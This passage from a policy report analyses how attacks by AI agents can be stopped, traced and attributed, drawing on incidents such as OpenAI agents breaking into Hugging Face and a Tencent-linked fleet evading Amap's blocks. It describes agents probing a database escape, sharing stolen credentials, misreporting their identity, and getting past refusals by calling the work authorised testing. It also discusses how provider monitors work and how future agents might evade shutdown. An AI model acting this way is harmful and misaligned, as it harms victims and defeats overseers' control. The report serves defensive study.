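The timestamps are more reliable than the conclusion that no person was involved. Clark had no access to the agent's instructions or settings and does not know where it got the database password. A prewritten program can also retry a login within seconds, but it is a less likely explanation here because the repair addressed a specific fault in how the agent had generated the password record. Clark also points to more than 600 distinct pieces of code, many with comments explaining the agent's choices.

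Clark works for Sysdig, which has a commercial interest in the case. Help Net Security repeats the 31-second figure in its coverage of a Sysdig product that stops agents' actions before they finish. The figure is the time the agent took to fix one mistake, not the time from break-in to harm. The agent spent about eight minutes testing whether it could break out of the database into the computer hosting it, and some of its behaviour recurred in sessions weeks apart. A defender might have had much longer than 31 seconds to stop the operation, but very little time between a failed step and the next attempt.

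### What providers do now

OpenAI stopped internal access to its long-running model after the GitHub post and similar incidents. Before restoring limited access, it added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less often.

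To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the mild outcome was partly luck.

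OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a broader system. Small classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity.

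OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within the next 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This monitoring is mandatory for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol have tools. It also covers all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states a wider goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools. Its examples are training, evaluations and the company's own coding agents, all of which are internal.

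Under this schedule, a stop could come an hour after the system finds a problem, while the invented example allows only a minute. An hour's delay could still have been short enough at Hugging Face, where agents shared working credentials nearly 19 hours before they obtained the company's server secrets. But they uploaded the file that exposed those secrets only three minutes before obtaining them, so the stop would have come in time only if the monitor had caught the earlier credential sharing.

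Staff must now pause a test by default unless they can show that a highest-priority alarm is false, and this rule may matter more than the two half-hours. If the new system gave an alarm like the one on 27 June that priority, staff would have to pause the test because they could not show that the alarm was false. OpenAI is also developing a way to end evaluations when the people it pages don't respond, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

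OpenAI's coding product Codex offers customers an optional "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks tool calls that need extra permissions before they run. It either blocks a risky call or asks the user. When OpenAI ran it on records of the Hugging Face attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging, but a replay cannot show what the agents would have tried after the first block.

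### Who can stop what

The provider can stop an agent by refusing further requests to the model. Without new output, the agent normally cannot choose another action, wherever its harness runs. But the provider has to find every copy. By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack. They then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI recognised its role. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations by type of agent or task.

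The deployer can pause the harness, remove a tool or withdraw a password for one agent without disturbing others. Sysdig's product, for example, can hold an attempt to read a risky credential until a person decides whether to allow it. It treats the password to a test system differently from the key to a live one. Its policies only raise alerts at first, so a company that never switches on enforcement will have a record of what happened, but the product won't stop the agent automatically.

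A company that rents out computers can switch off a machine or cut its network connection, which also stops any scripts the agent left running there. However, it may have to shut down an innocent customer. During the July attack, agents broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal and used it to launch further attacks. Closing that application would have cut off the agents but also interrupted the customer's service.

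A victim can revoke stolen credentials and disconnect servers without knowing who the attacker is. At Hugging Face, a script on the compromised machines fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset on the company's own site. The company could have cut that channel by removing the dataset, though the agents might have set up another.

Stopping an agent does not necessarily remove what it left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code from the earlier attack in Artifactory's storage and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts, disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and begin rebuilding the affected systems. The time to act therefore has to include clean-up if another agent could use what remains.

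### When stopping does harm

Wrongly stopping an agent is most dangerous when the agent is defending a system. If a defender's agent appears to be hacking and a monitor pauses it for ten minutes, an attacker as quick as JADEPUFFER can use that time to fix mistakes and go further. An attacker might also trigger the pause deliberately, perhaps by planting text in a log that makes the defender's agent appear hijacked.

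Defenders need tools that keep working during an attack. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* notes that Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM 5.2, an open-source model from Z.ai. A victim can run such a model on its own computers, where no provider's monitor can interrupt it, though Hugging Face may have chosen it for other reasons.

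In an essential service, when an agent is stopped matters as much as whether it is stopped. Suppose a hospital's agent is moving patient records to a new database. If a monitor kills the agent halfway through, doctors may find some records in neither place. It would be safer to hold the next batch and keep the old database running until a person checks the work. The hospital would have to design this fallback before the agent starts, because a monitor cannot determine a safe stopping point from a suspicious command alone.

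Broad stops also interrupt useful work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems, which suggests that the pause had interrupted some of that work too.

Automatically holding only high-risk actions would avoid much of this burden. Apollo Research's candidates include making payments, messaging outsiders, deleting things outside the scope of the task, exposing internal systems to the internet, turning off logs and starting new agents outside the monitor's view. The last two deserve a hold even when they do no immediate damage, because they make it harder to stop an agent later. Apollo Research recommends never blocking actions with severity scores from 1 to 3, and always blocking the most critical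 ones.

Under such a policy, the health charity's agent could read public statistics without interruption, but the harness would pause its attempt to log in to the archive. The policy would still miss an attack split into steps that each look routine.

### What the fourth premise requires

A provider or deployer can stop an agent in time if its harness waits for a decision before dangerous actions and someone has the authority to refuse them. Alerts can also be enough for attacks that show warning signs hours in advance, if the activity stops by default when nobody can explain the alarm. A victim of someone else's agent is much less likely to stop it in time, because the victim cannot make that agent wait.

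In a joint scheme between the United States and China, an agent has to be stopped first at the company or on the computers involved. If it is a minute from doing harm, one government doesn't have time to call the other and ask it to intervene.

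## Tracing an action to an agent, a person or a state

The fifth premise is that investigators can trace an attack to a party whom someone can compel to stop. Attribution can mean answering any of five questions:

- Which model chose the action?
- Which running agent took it? Hundreds of agents may use the same model at once.
- Which account did the agent use, at an AI company or at a company that rents out computers?
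- Which person or organisation set the agent to work?
- Which state, if any, is legally responsible?

Tracing an attack to a model, an account or an organisation may not show which person or state is responsible. GTG-1002 used an American model, but Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. When OpenAI's agents attacked through the hijacked application on Modal, the account behind it belonged to an innocent customer. Once OpenAI recognised its role in the Hugging Face attack, it was clear which organisation had run the agents, but that did not make the US government responsible.

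### From a network address to a person

Suppose an intruder copies files from a hospital's server, and the hospital has only a network address to start from. Tracing the intruder to a person takes records from several organisations.

| Where the record is | Record needed | Who must release it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Address, port and exact time of the connection | The hospital | Which cloud company controls the address |
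| Cloud host | Which customer was using the address at that moment | The cloud company | A customer account and a machine |
| Deployer | The harness's trace and sign-in log | The cloud company's customer | The agent, its task and the user who started it |
| Provider | Requests and outputs stored under an account | The AI company | The model, and perhaps other targets |
| Payment and identity services | Card, identity and telephone records | Banks, employers or telephone companies | A probable person |

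The time has to be exact because a cloud company can give the same address to another customer minutes later. The cloud company will usually want its customer's consent or a legal order before it releases anything. If the company is abroad, the hospital's government may have to ask the other country's authorities for help, which often takes months. A deployer who is the attacker will probably delete the trace or refuse to hand it over. Investigators can then try to go straight from the cloud company to the AI provider, since the cloud company's network records may show which provider the machine was contacting.

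The last step is less certain than it looks in the table. A sign-in record identifies an account but not necessarily the person using it, who may have stolen the password or paid for the account with a stolen card.

The hospital can also publish the intruder's address and the names of the copied files, so that each provider can search its own traces for them. OpenAI recognised its role in the Hugging Face attack through a similar match of stolen credentials. Searching this way is much faster than making five separate requests, but each provider has to go through the records of many innocent customers.

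According to an opinion article in The New Indian Express, a United Nations scientific panel found that the evidence in that case was spread over several organisations, so no single company's logs contained all of it. Attackers can spread evidence further on purpose. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign that used the open model DeepSeek for simple scouting and Claude for the harder work. It also cites an experiment that divided the writing of malicious code between two models. The combination succeeded 43 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for the models on their own.

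### How an agent identifier works

An identifier attached to an agent's traffic could shorten this search. Alan Chan of GovAI and his co-authors developed the idea in several papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running instance, such as one chat session, its own identifier, just as a registration number identifies one particular Boeing 747. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that when several agents split up a harmful task, identifiers could link them to the agent that created them.

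The identifier has to work outside the deployer's systems. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which are meaningful only within one organisation, from global ones. "Session 88" in the charity's harness is local, so the health ministry could not use it.

If the charity's agent had a global identifier, it would use it as follows:

1. The charity's software creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to an issuer, such as the provider or a registration service.
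2. The issuer checks that the charity controls the agent and signs a credential with the agent's identifier, public key, owner and expiry date. In *AgentDID* (2026), a qualified issuer can also check claims about the agent, such as whether it complies with data protection rules.
3. When the agent requests a page from the ministry, the harness signs the request with the private key. The signature also covers the time and a random number that the harness never reuses.
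4. The ministry's server looks up the public key and checks the signature. In *AIP* (2026), the server can find the key in a signed document at a fixed place on the owner's website.

The time and the random number prevent an eavesdropper from copying a signed request and sending it again. *aiAuthZ* (2026) applies the same kind of check to messages that users send to agents. By default, it rejects a message if its timestamp falls outside a 300-second window. It also rejects any message whose random number it has already received.

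A valid signature proves only that the sender had the private key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an agent's identity, so the signature doesn't establish that a language model is involved. Even if the agent is real, the signature doesn't show whether its operator asked for the action or a stranger hijacked the agent.

An intruder may also have stolen the key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reports that agents today typically get secrets that anyone can copy and use, and proposes keeping the keys in hardware and recording which person authorised each action. Copying the key would then be much harder, though an intruder who controls the agent's computer might still get requests signed.

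### Traffic without an identifier

An attacker can avoid all of this by sending unsigned requests. Most websites accept them because people's browsers and ordinary programs don't sign their requests either. An attacker running their own harness has no reason to include an identifier.

Attackers become easier to find as more honest agents identify themselves, but most of the benefit comes when almost all of them do. Suppose a power company has a connection point that only agents use, and it receives 100,000 requests a day, including 10 from attackers without identifiers. If 95 percent of the honest requests carry identifiers, about 5,000 do not, and the attackers' share of unidentified requests is 0.2 percent, twenty times their share of all requests. If only half of the honest requests carry identifiers, the attackers' share only doubles, to 0.02 percent. Once almost all honest requests carry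 identifiers, the company could refuse those that don't, which would be more useful than raising an alarm for each one.

This works much less well on a public website, where people and older programs also arrive without identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that services with mixed traffic would find it hard to require identifiers, and that extending them to all software could be infeasible. A defender could instead try to detect unidentified agents by their behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) evaluates a rule that flags a program on a company computer if it runs code, has an encrypted web connection open, and has started a command shell. Ordinary developer tools can probably match that pattern too. The rule also needs access to the computer where the agent runs, which the victim of an outside attack doesn't have.

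Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore start with critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, where operators can control who connects. Their persistent identifiers would create records of agent activity where almost none exist now. They want governments to require or reward adoption by infrastructure operators, and to prepare institutions that can match identifiers across organisations. They also recommend agreeing on shared standards before incompatible commercial ones take hold.

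Several of those standards are in progress. Web Bot Auth, which came out of discussions at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, checks signed web requests against registered public keys. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists IETF drafts on how an agent can act on a user's behalf and carry its identity between organisations. Companies don't have to adopt these proposals. *AI Identity* (2026) surveys related schemes, including credentials that tie an agent to its human or corporate owner. Agent IDs that lead back to an owner are one measure Chinese regulators could introduce, according to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026).

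These efforts mostly help with agents whose owners don't try to conceal their identity. They are still useful, because the Indian organisations could have used a reliable identifier on an OpenAI or Anthropic test agent to find out whom to call, if they had checked their logs.

### Moltbook's owners and agents

Moltbook, the social network with about 88 agents for every human owner, already had basic identifiers. Each agent had a name and a secret key, and the site kept a table of owners with their email addresses. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, shows that those records could prove little.

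Anyone could register millions of agents on the site with a simple program. People could also post as agents, and the site had no way to check whether a language model had written a post. A misconfigured database had exposed every agent's keys, so a stranger who copied one could post under that agent's name. Gal Nagli of Wiz, who told Fortune (2026) about the problem, could also edit existing posts.

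If a Moltbook agent had posted a hidden instruction that hijacked other agents, the site could have found the account and, in most cases, an email address for its owner. But it could not have established which model wrote the post, or whether a model wrote it at all. While the keys were exposed, it also could not have ruled out that someone else had used the account. Moltbook fixed the database within hours of Wiz's warning, but the fix did not make the earlier posts easier to attribute.

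If the ownership records are reliable, one owner with 88 agents is easier to find than 88 separate people, so the ratio of 88 to one is less of an obstacle than it seems. The difficulty, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak, is that thousands of agents may act for one person with no outward sign that they aren't human users. An outsider who sees 88 accounts agreeing with each other may take them for 88 people.

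### The fleet on Tencent Cloud

In October 2026, researchers outside any AI company traced a group of agents. They had no access to a provider's or deployer's records. The researchers, who called themselves Swarmchasers, had earlier searched the web for traces of other agents by looking for odd names and phrases that those agents reused, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

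Between 28 September and 8 October, the agents made more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The data they sought included which gate most visitors to Chengdu Zoo use. When Amap blocked them, they tried other methods, including using access keys that other companies had left in public code. Most attempts failed, and the researchers found no access to private systems, so this case was much less serious than the one involving Hugging Face.

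The agents left evidence because they used public tools. They opened Amap pages through urlquery.net, a security service that publishes a record of every scan, and sent results to inboxes on another site, which reveals the network address that created each inbox. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that 15 of the 16 inboxes that researchers could initially read came from Tencent Cloud. Some of the agents' requests also carried the name of a forwarding server, "hysandbox-ats", which suggested a link to Tencent's Hunyuan models. One of these requests reached an inbox 35 seconds before the inbox's address was public anywhere, so it almost certainly came from the system that created the inbox.

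This still left most of the five questions open. According to Exame's *Agentes de IA tentam driblar proteções do 'Google Maps' chinês* (2026), that was because anyone can rent Tencent Cloud, whoever runs a forwarding server chooses its name, and no record identified the model.

The agents' own statements were misleading. They had labelled 211 of 2,048 scans "claude", and when the researchers left hidden text inviting them to write in, one replied that it was Claude, running in Anthropic's coding software. The researchers doubted this because, in their tests, Claude models never put their own name in such a label, while one of Tencent's models called itself Claude in 29 of 36 answers. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports their preferred explanation, that Tencent had given the agents instructions like those in Anthropic's software, and that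 these instructions told them to use the name Claude.

Two days after the full report, Tencent said that the agents were part of an evaluation of other companies' models and that the activity did not come from Hunyuan, according to The Indian Express' *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*. If so, the researchers had found the right organisation, but the early evidence had pointed to the wrong model. Outsiders can't check Tencent's account, which clears its own product, and the company did not name the models it was evaluating. But Tencent had little reason to say it was running the agents if it wasn't.

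Tracing the activity this far required no break-in or court order, but it depended on the agents' carelessness. An agent that sent its results to a private server would have left far less for outsiders to find.

### When one government accuses another

Technical attribution connects the evidence from an attack to an actor, with some degree of confidence. It often ends with a label for a pattern of activity, such as GTG ("Generative Threat Group"), which Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) defines as an internal name for an actor that misuses AI. Political attribution is a government's decision to blame another state, usually in public. That decision also depends on secret intelligence, the views of allies and what the government wants to happen next.

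Analysts can describe the person behind an attack without attributing it to a state. The security company Hunt.io investigated agents that attacked targets including a party archive in Taiwan and an Indonesian ministry. Its report, *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), describes the operator's language but does not attribute the campaign to a government. Anthropic did name a state sponsor for GTG-1002, but it did not publish the evidence for that attribution.

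Governments have no agreed standard of proof for public accusations. A group of UN experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed in 2015 that tracing an attack to a country's territory or networks may not be enough to blame that country, and that states should substantiate their accusations. Several Western governments hold that international law does not require them to publish their evidence. Intelligence agencies express their conclusions as low, moderate or high confidence, and even high confidence is not certainty. The International Court of Justice has set a higher standard for charges of exceptional gravity, requiring "fully conclusive" evidence.

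AI agents weaken some of the evidence that analysts have relied on. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that reused code exposed the connections between three pieces of malicious software, Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame. An agent, however, can write new code for each target. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also cite a malicious program designed to have Google's Gemini rewrite its entire code every hour. Csernatoni and Pawlak add that attribution is becoming more vulnerable to machine-generated false signals.

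The "claude" labels are a harmless example. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese power company, an investigator who believed the labels could have blamed an American model, and a government that reacted quickly could then have blamed the United States.

### Responsibility when nobody intended the attack

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state is responsible for the acts of its organs, such as an army or intelligence service, even when they exceed their authority. It is also responsible for the acts of private people who follow its instructions or act under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has interpreted control strictly, as "effective control" over the operation. The rules generally do not require intent, unless the obligation the state broke requires it.

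No international court seems to have applied these rules to an AI agent, but the outcome would probably depend on who operates it. If an intelligence service's agent exceeds its task and damages a foreign hospital, the state would probably be responsible, because the service chose to use the agent. If a private company's test agent does the same damage and no official was involved, it is not the state's act. The hardest case is a private group that a government pays to spy and whose agent destroys data nobody told it to touch. The government could argue that it never controlled that part of the operation.

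A state may still have a duty to act on an attack it did not carry out. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. States disagree about how far this rule binds them in cyberspace. Where the rule applies, a government warned through the incident channel could no longer claim ignorance of the attack.

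The trace is valuable evidence because it contains the task the agent was given. But a company in the accused country would have to supply it, and the accuser might suspect a forgery. A foreign party that had received the log's latest hash before the dispute began could confirm that nobody had changed the entries since. It still could not tell whether the task disguised the operator's real aim, because an intelligence service could deliberately give an agent an innocent-looking task that can be completed only by breaking into a system.

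Private operators can create the same situation by accident. TechRadar's *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* argues that if a test asks for data that only Amap displays, behind defences the agent can't legitimately pass, bypassing them is almost the only way to answer correctly, and that Tencent avoids this awkward point by calling the behaviour "unintended". OpenAI had also given its agents some tasks that were probably impossible.

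Criminal laws against hacking usually require intent to gain access, so they fit these cases badly. Negligence fits better because it depends on what a careful operator should have foreseen. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both provider and deployer and had weeks of warnings, so it has nobody else to blame. Responsibility is harder to divide when the health charity combines one company's model with another's harness and asks only for a table of medicine spending. The charity chose the permissions, the software supplier may have set careless defaults, and the provider trained the model to keep trying. A court would want to know which of them could have prevented the break-in most easily.

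### How much tracing is enough

Stopping an attack takes less attribution than punishing someone for it. The hospital only needs to find the cloud company, which can disconnect the machine without knowing which model, person or state is behind the attack. This part of the premise often holds, because many agents run on rented computers or call a commercial model. It fails if the attacker owns the computers, or if the company that controls them won't act.

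The Swarmchasers published their first findings on 4 October and named Tencent Cloud. The agents paused for about eight hours the next day and then continued until 8 October. Tencent has not explained why, and outside researchers had no power to make the company stop the agents sooner.

Rival governments care most about whether a state is responsible, but that takes the longest to establish and requires evidence that the accused state may hold. In the first hours of an attack, a government will probably know little more than which country's computers the traffic comes from. Under the UN experts' standard, that may not be enough to accuse a state, but it is enough to ask the other government to have those computers switched off.

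## Agents that no AI company can watch

The sixth premise is that the dangerous agents run where a cooperating party can watch them. GTG-1002 met this condition because it used Claude through Anthropic's own service, where a team was looking for abuse. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) predicts that most AI-enabled attacks will be less visible. It adds that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or conventional methods. An attacker can avoid a provider's monitoring by downloading an open-weight model and running it privately. How much this weakens joint monitoring depends on how capable such models are and who else can still see the agent.

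### What the cloud host can still see

When someone else runs an open-weight model, the company that trained it receives no data and cannot read the trace, check requests for signs of an attack, ban the user or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that this loss of control is permanent, because copies of the model stay in circulation. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but anyone who has the parameters can often undo that training, and sometimes doesn't need to. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

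The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so many attackers will rent machines from a cloud company. The company knows which account is paying, how hard the processors are working, which addresses the machines contact and how much data they send. It doesn't normally read what customers keep in memory or on disk, and some cloud products encrypt memory so that the company can't read it. Processor use looks much the same whether a model is writing attack code or answering a shop's customers.

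Network traffic reveals more. If a harness tries passwords on thousands of other computers, the host can see the pattern, and the victims may complain. But an attacker can rent a machine for the model from one company and run the harness at another. The first company then sees a busy model exchanging encrypted messages with a single address, while the second sees the password attempts but has no model on its machines. The machines may also be gone before a complaint arrives. According to Fortune (2026), the agent that attacked Hugging Face worked from a series of temporary cloud environments.

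| Where the model runs | Who receives the instructions and tool calls | What a cloud host can see | Who can cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model at its developer | The developer | The harness's connections, if its machine is rented | The developer |
| Open-weight model at a company that sells access to it | That company | The same | That company, though the attacker can move to another |
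| Open-weight model on a rented machine | Only the attacker | The account, processor use and connections | The cloud host |
| Open-weight model on the attacker's own machine | Only the attacker | Nothing, unless the attack passes through rented machines | An internet company or the police |

An attacker who chooses an open-weight model may still use it through a provider. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran a DeepSeek model in the open-source harness Hermes. The attacker used DeepSeek's own service, so DeepSeek received the requests.

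In a session in May, the agent gave up on one kind of software after finding few promising targets and chose another by itself. It found 25,209 systems in China running the new software, sampled about 100 and probed about 40. Three had vulnerable versions, but the agent could not break into any of them. Working by hand, the attacker stole data from three organisations through a different flaw.

Unit 42 does not report any action by DeepSeek. Unit 42 discovered the operation because the agent, following an instruction to share files, had put the attacker's whole working folder on the open internet. A provider could have watched this agent from the start if it had been looking for attacks and willing to stop them.

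### Four to seven months

The best models are closed, so an attacker who switches to an open-weight model gives up some ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by four months on average since January. AISI measured the lag in hacking ability by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, then comparing their release dates.

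| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| Attack on a simulated company network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The gap in hacking ability has narrowed; it was six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025. These findings can both be true, since they concern different skills and AISI's newer figure rests on only two models. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

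The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish the model's parameters later that month. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

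But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, dates from April, so the first success by a model intended for open release came about three months later. Such models are taking longer to match the reliability of the best closed models, which complete the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. Kimi K3 was further behind on a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never turned one into full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average.

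The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model can defeat a well-run security team. CAISI concludes that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

A gap of this size lets monitoring delay attacks. Suppose a closed model released in January is the first that can break into a certain kind of hospital network. Until some time between May and August, an attacker who needs that ability has to send requests to the model's provider, where a monitor can read them. After that, the attacker can probably use an open-weight model privately. Monitoring only postpones the break-in unless the hospital uses those months to repair the weakness. The provider's monitor can help by showing which weaknesses attackers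 are trying.

This calculation assumes that the attacker needs the newest ability and has no other source for it. A state with its own AI laboratory might have a model that it never releases, and a thief might steal one. Many targets are also weak enough for an older model to breach.

### The July attack on Taiwan

The best-known attack with open-source agents hit targets of that kind. On 12 August 2026 the Financial Times reported on research by Dream, an Israeli security company, into an attack on a government that Dream did not name. The next day, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against Taiwanese government agencies in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026).

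Dream had found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the attackers' workspace. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) gives the fullest account of the archive. Up to eight agents worked in parallel, in twelve waves over about four days. They mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The accounts had predictable passwords, and 84 of the 85 gave access to internal systems without any further check. Between waves, the agents searched public sources for techniques that suited the systems they had found.

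The agents ran in two open-source harnesses, Hermes and OpenClaw. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the models were also open-source, but this is less certain. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck notes that Dream did not identify the model. An open-source harness can just as easily send requests to a closed model. The model reportedly refused some steps until the attackers described the work as authorised security testing, but both open-source and closed models can behave this way. If the model was hosted, a provider received every request and might have been able to stop the attack.

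The degree of autonomy is also in dispute. Dream calls the attack "near-autonomous", while the ministry describes a mixture of manual operations and attacks assisted by agents (Al-Monitor, 2026). People at least chose the targets and built the system. The figures for accounts and records come from Dream, not the ministry. Dream published no technical details that other defenders could search for, and Hogue-Spears found its report inconsistent about whether the attackers had installed back doors. In the passage that CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the agents scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, though according to some headlines the attack hit them.

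Dream suspects a Chinese operator because the attackers' internal notes were in simplified Chinese. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an analysis by the security vendor Tenable, notes that no second company had confirmed a link to a Chinese state body by mid-August.

Taiwan's own monitoring units detected the attack, apparently without help from an AI company, but the ministry's alerts did not begin until 20 July. Tenable dates the attack to 1–4 July, so the alerts began sixteen days after it ended. The ministry has not published the date its staff first noticed signs of the attack.

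### Agents that run for months

The Taiwan attackers had to build and adjust their system by hand. Researchers have begun to plan for agents that would need much less help, which they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. A HACCA could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. According to a rough projection, the first HACCAs will appear between 2028 and 2030 if AI's abilities in software and hacking keep doubling every seven or eight months.

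To last that long, a HACCA would have to keep its own computers running, coordinate many copies of itself, get money and processors, avoid detection and shutdown, and improve its methods as defences change. It might spread its model across many machines, so that losing one would not stop it. It could get processors from shops and small suppliers as well as large cloud companies, or break into other people's cloud accounts. It might also route its traffic through a chain of computers to hide where it runs.

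These activities could let people outside the AI industry notice the agent. For instance, a cloud customer could find an unexpected computing bill, or a bank could question a payment. A human operator could buy the machines instead, but the purchases might lead investigators to the operator, who therefore has a reason to leave the buying to the agent.

Proposed ways to find HACCAs include sharing signs of their activity among defenders, setting up decoys and requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. Customer checks would also help against simpler agents on rented machines, though someone using a stolen cloud account would pass them. The researchers present these measures as starting points and have not shown that they work.

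### Watching from the target's side

A target can watch for intruders wherever their model runs. Kraprayoon and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, base their scheme on several layers of detection, so that an agent that gets past one layer may still set off another. They propose five:

- identifiers for agents that connect to critical infrastructure
- decoy systems, or honeypots
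- AI systems that sort through defenders' alerts
- a standard format for AI providers' warnings about agents
- an exchange where AI and cloud companies would combine what they see and act together

The warnings and the exchange depend on AI companies being able to monitor the attacking agent. Defenders can run honeypots and sort alerts on their own, so these measures also work against a privately run agent.

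A shared set of honeypots, or decoy systems, could give early warning of agents that search the whole internet for victims. The agent in Unit 42's case probed about 40 of roughly 25,000 systems. If 250 decoys had been among them, about 1 percent of the total, and the agent had chosen at random, it would have had a 33 percent chance of probing at least one. With 1,300 decoys, about 5 percent, the chance would have been 87 percent. The decoys would be much less useful against the Taiwan attackers, who started from one government portal.

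When an attacker has chosen a specific target, the decoy has to be inside that target's network. The health charity could put a fake password for its archive in a file that no program or employee uses. An intruder who tried the password would set off an alarm, and so would the charity's own agent if it went beyond its task. As with other honeypots, few of these alarms would be false.

A decoy can also help show whether the visitor is a language model. An ordinary attack program ignores an instruction hidden in a page's text, but an agent may follow it, as one did when the Swarmchasers left a message for the fleet on Tencent Cloud. This test will probably work less well as models get better at resisting hidden instructions, and an agent that detects signs of a trap may leave without doing anything.

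Operators of critical infrastructure can also check the traffic that reaches their real systems. Hogue-Spears thinks the Taiwan attack would have looked like a routine security scan in ordinary logs. An alarm that counts requests from each address could miss it, because several agents can divide the requests among many addresses. He recommends following what each account does next, such as logging in with a guessed password and then opening systems it has never used. The ministry adds that agents use backup and test systems as stepping stones, so those deserve the same attention as the main ones.

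All of this produces more alerts than people can read. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, according to Al-Monitor. If sorting software passed one in a thousand to a person, and each took fifteen minutes to check, the work would require more than 80 people a day. Sorting software helped Hugging Face notice its intruders, but only after they were inside. A provider that reads the trace can sometimes see the plan before the agent first connects to the victim.

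### The objection that attackers will leave

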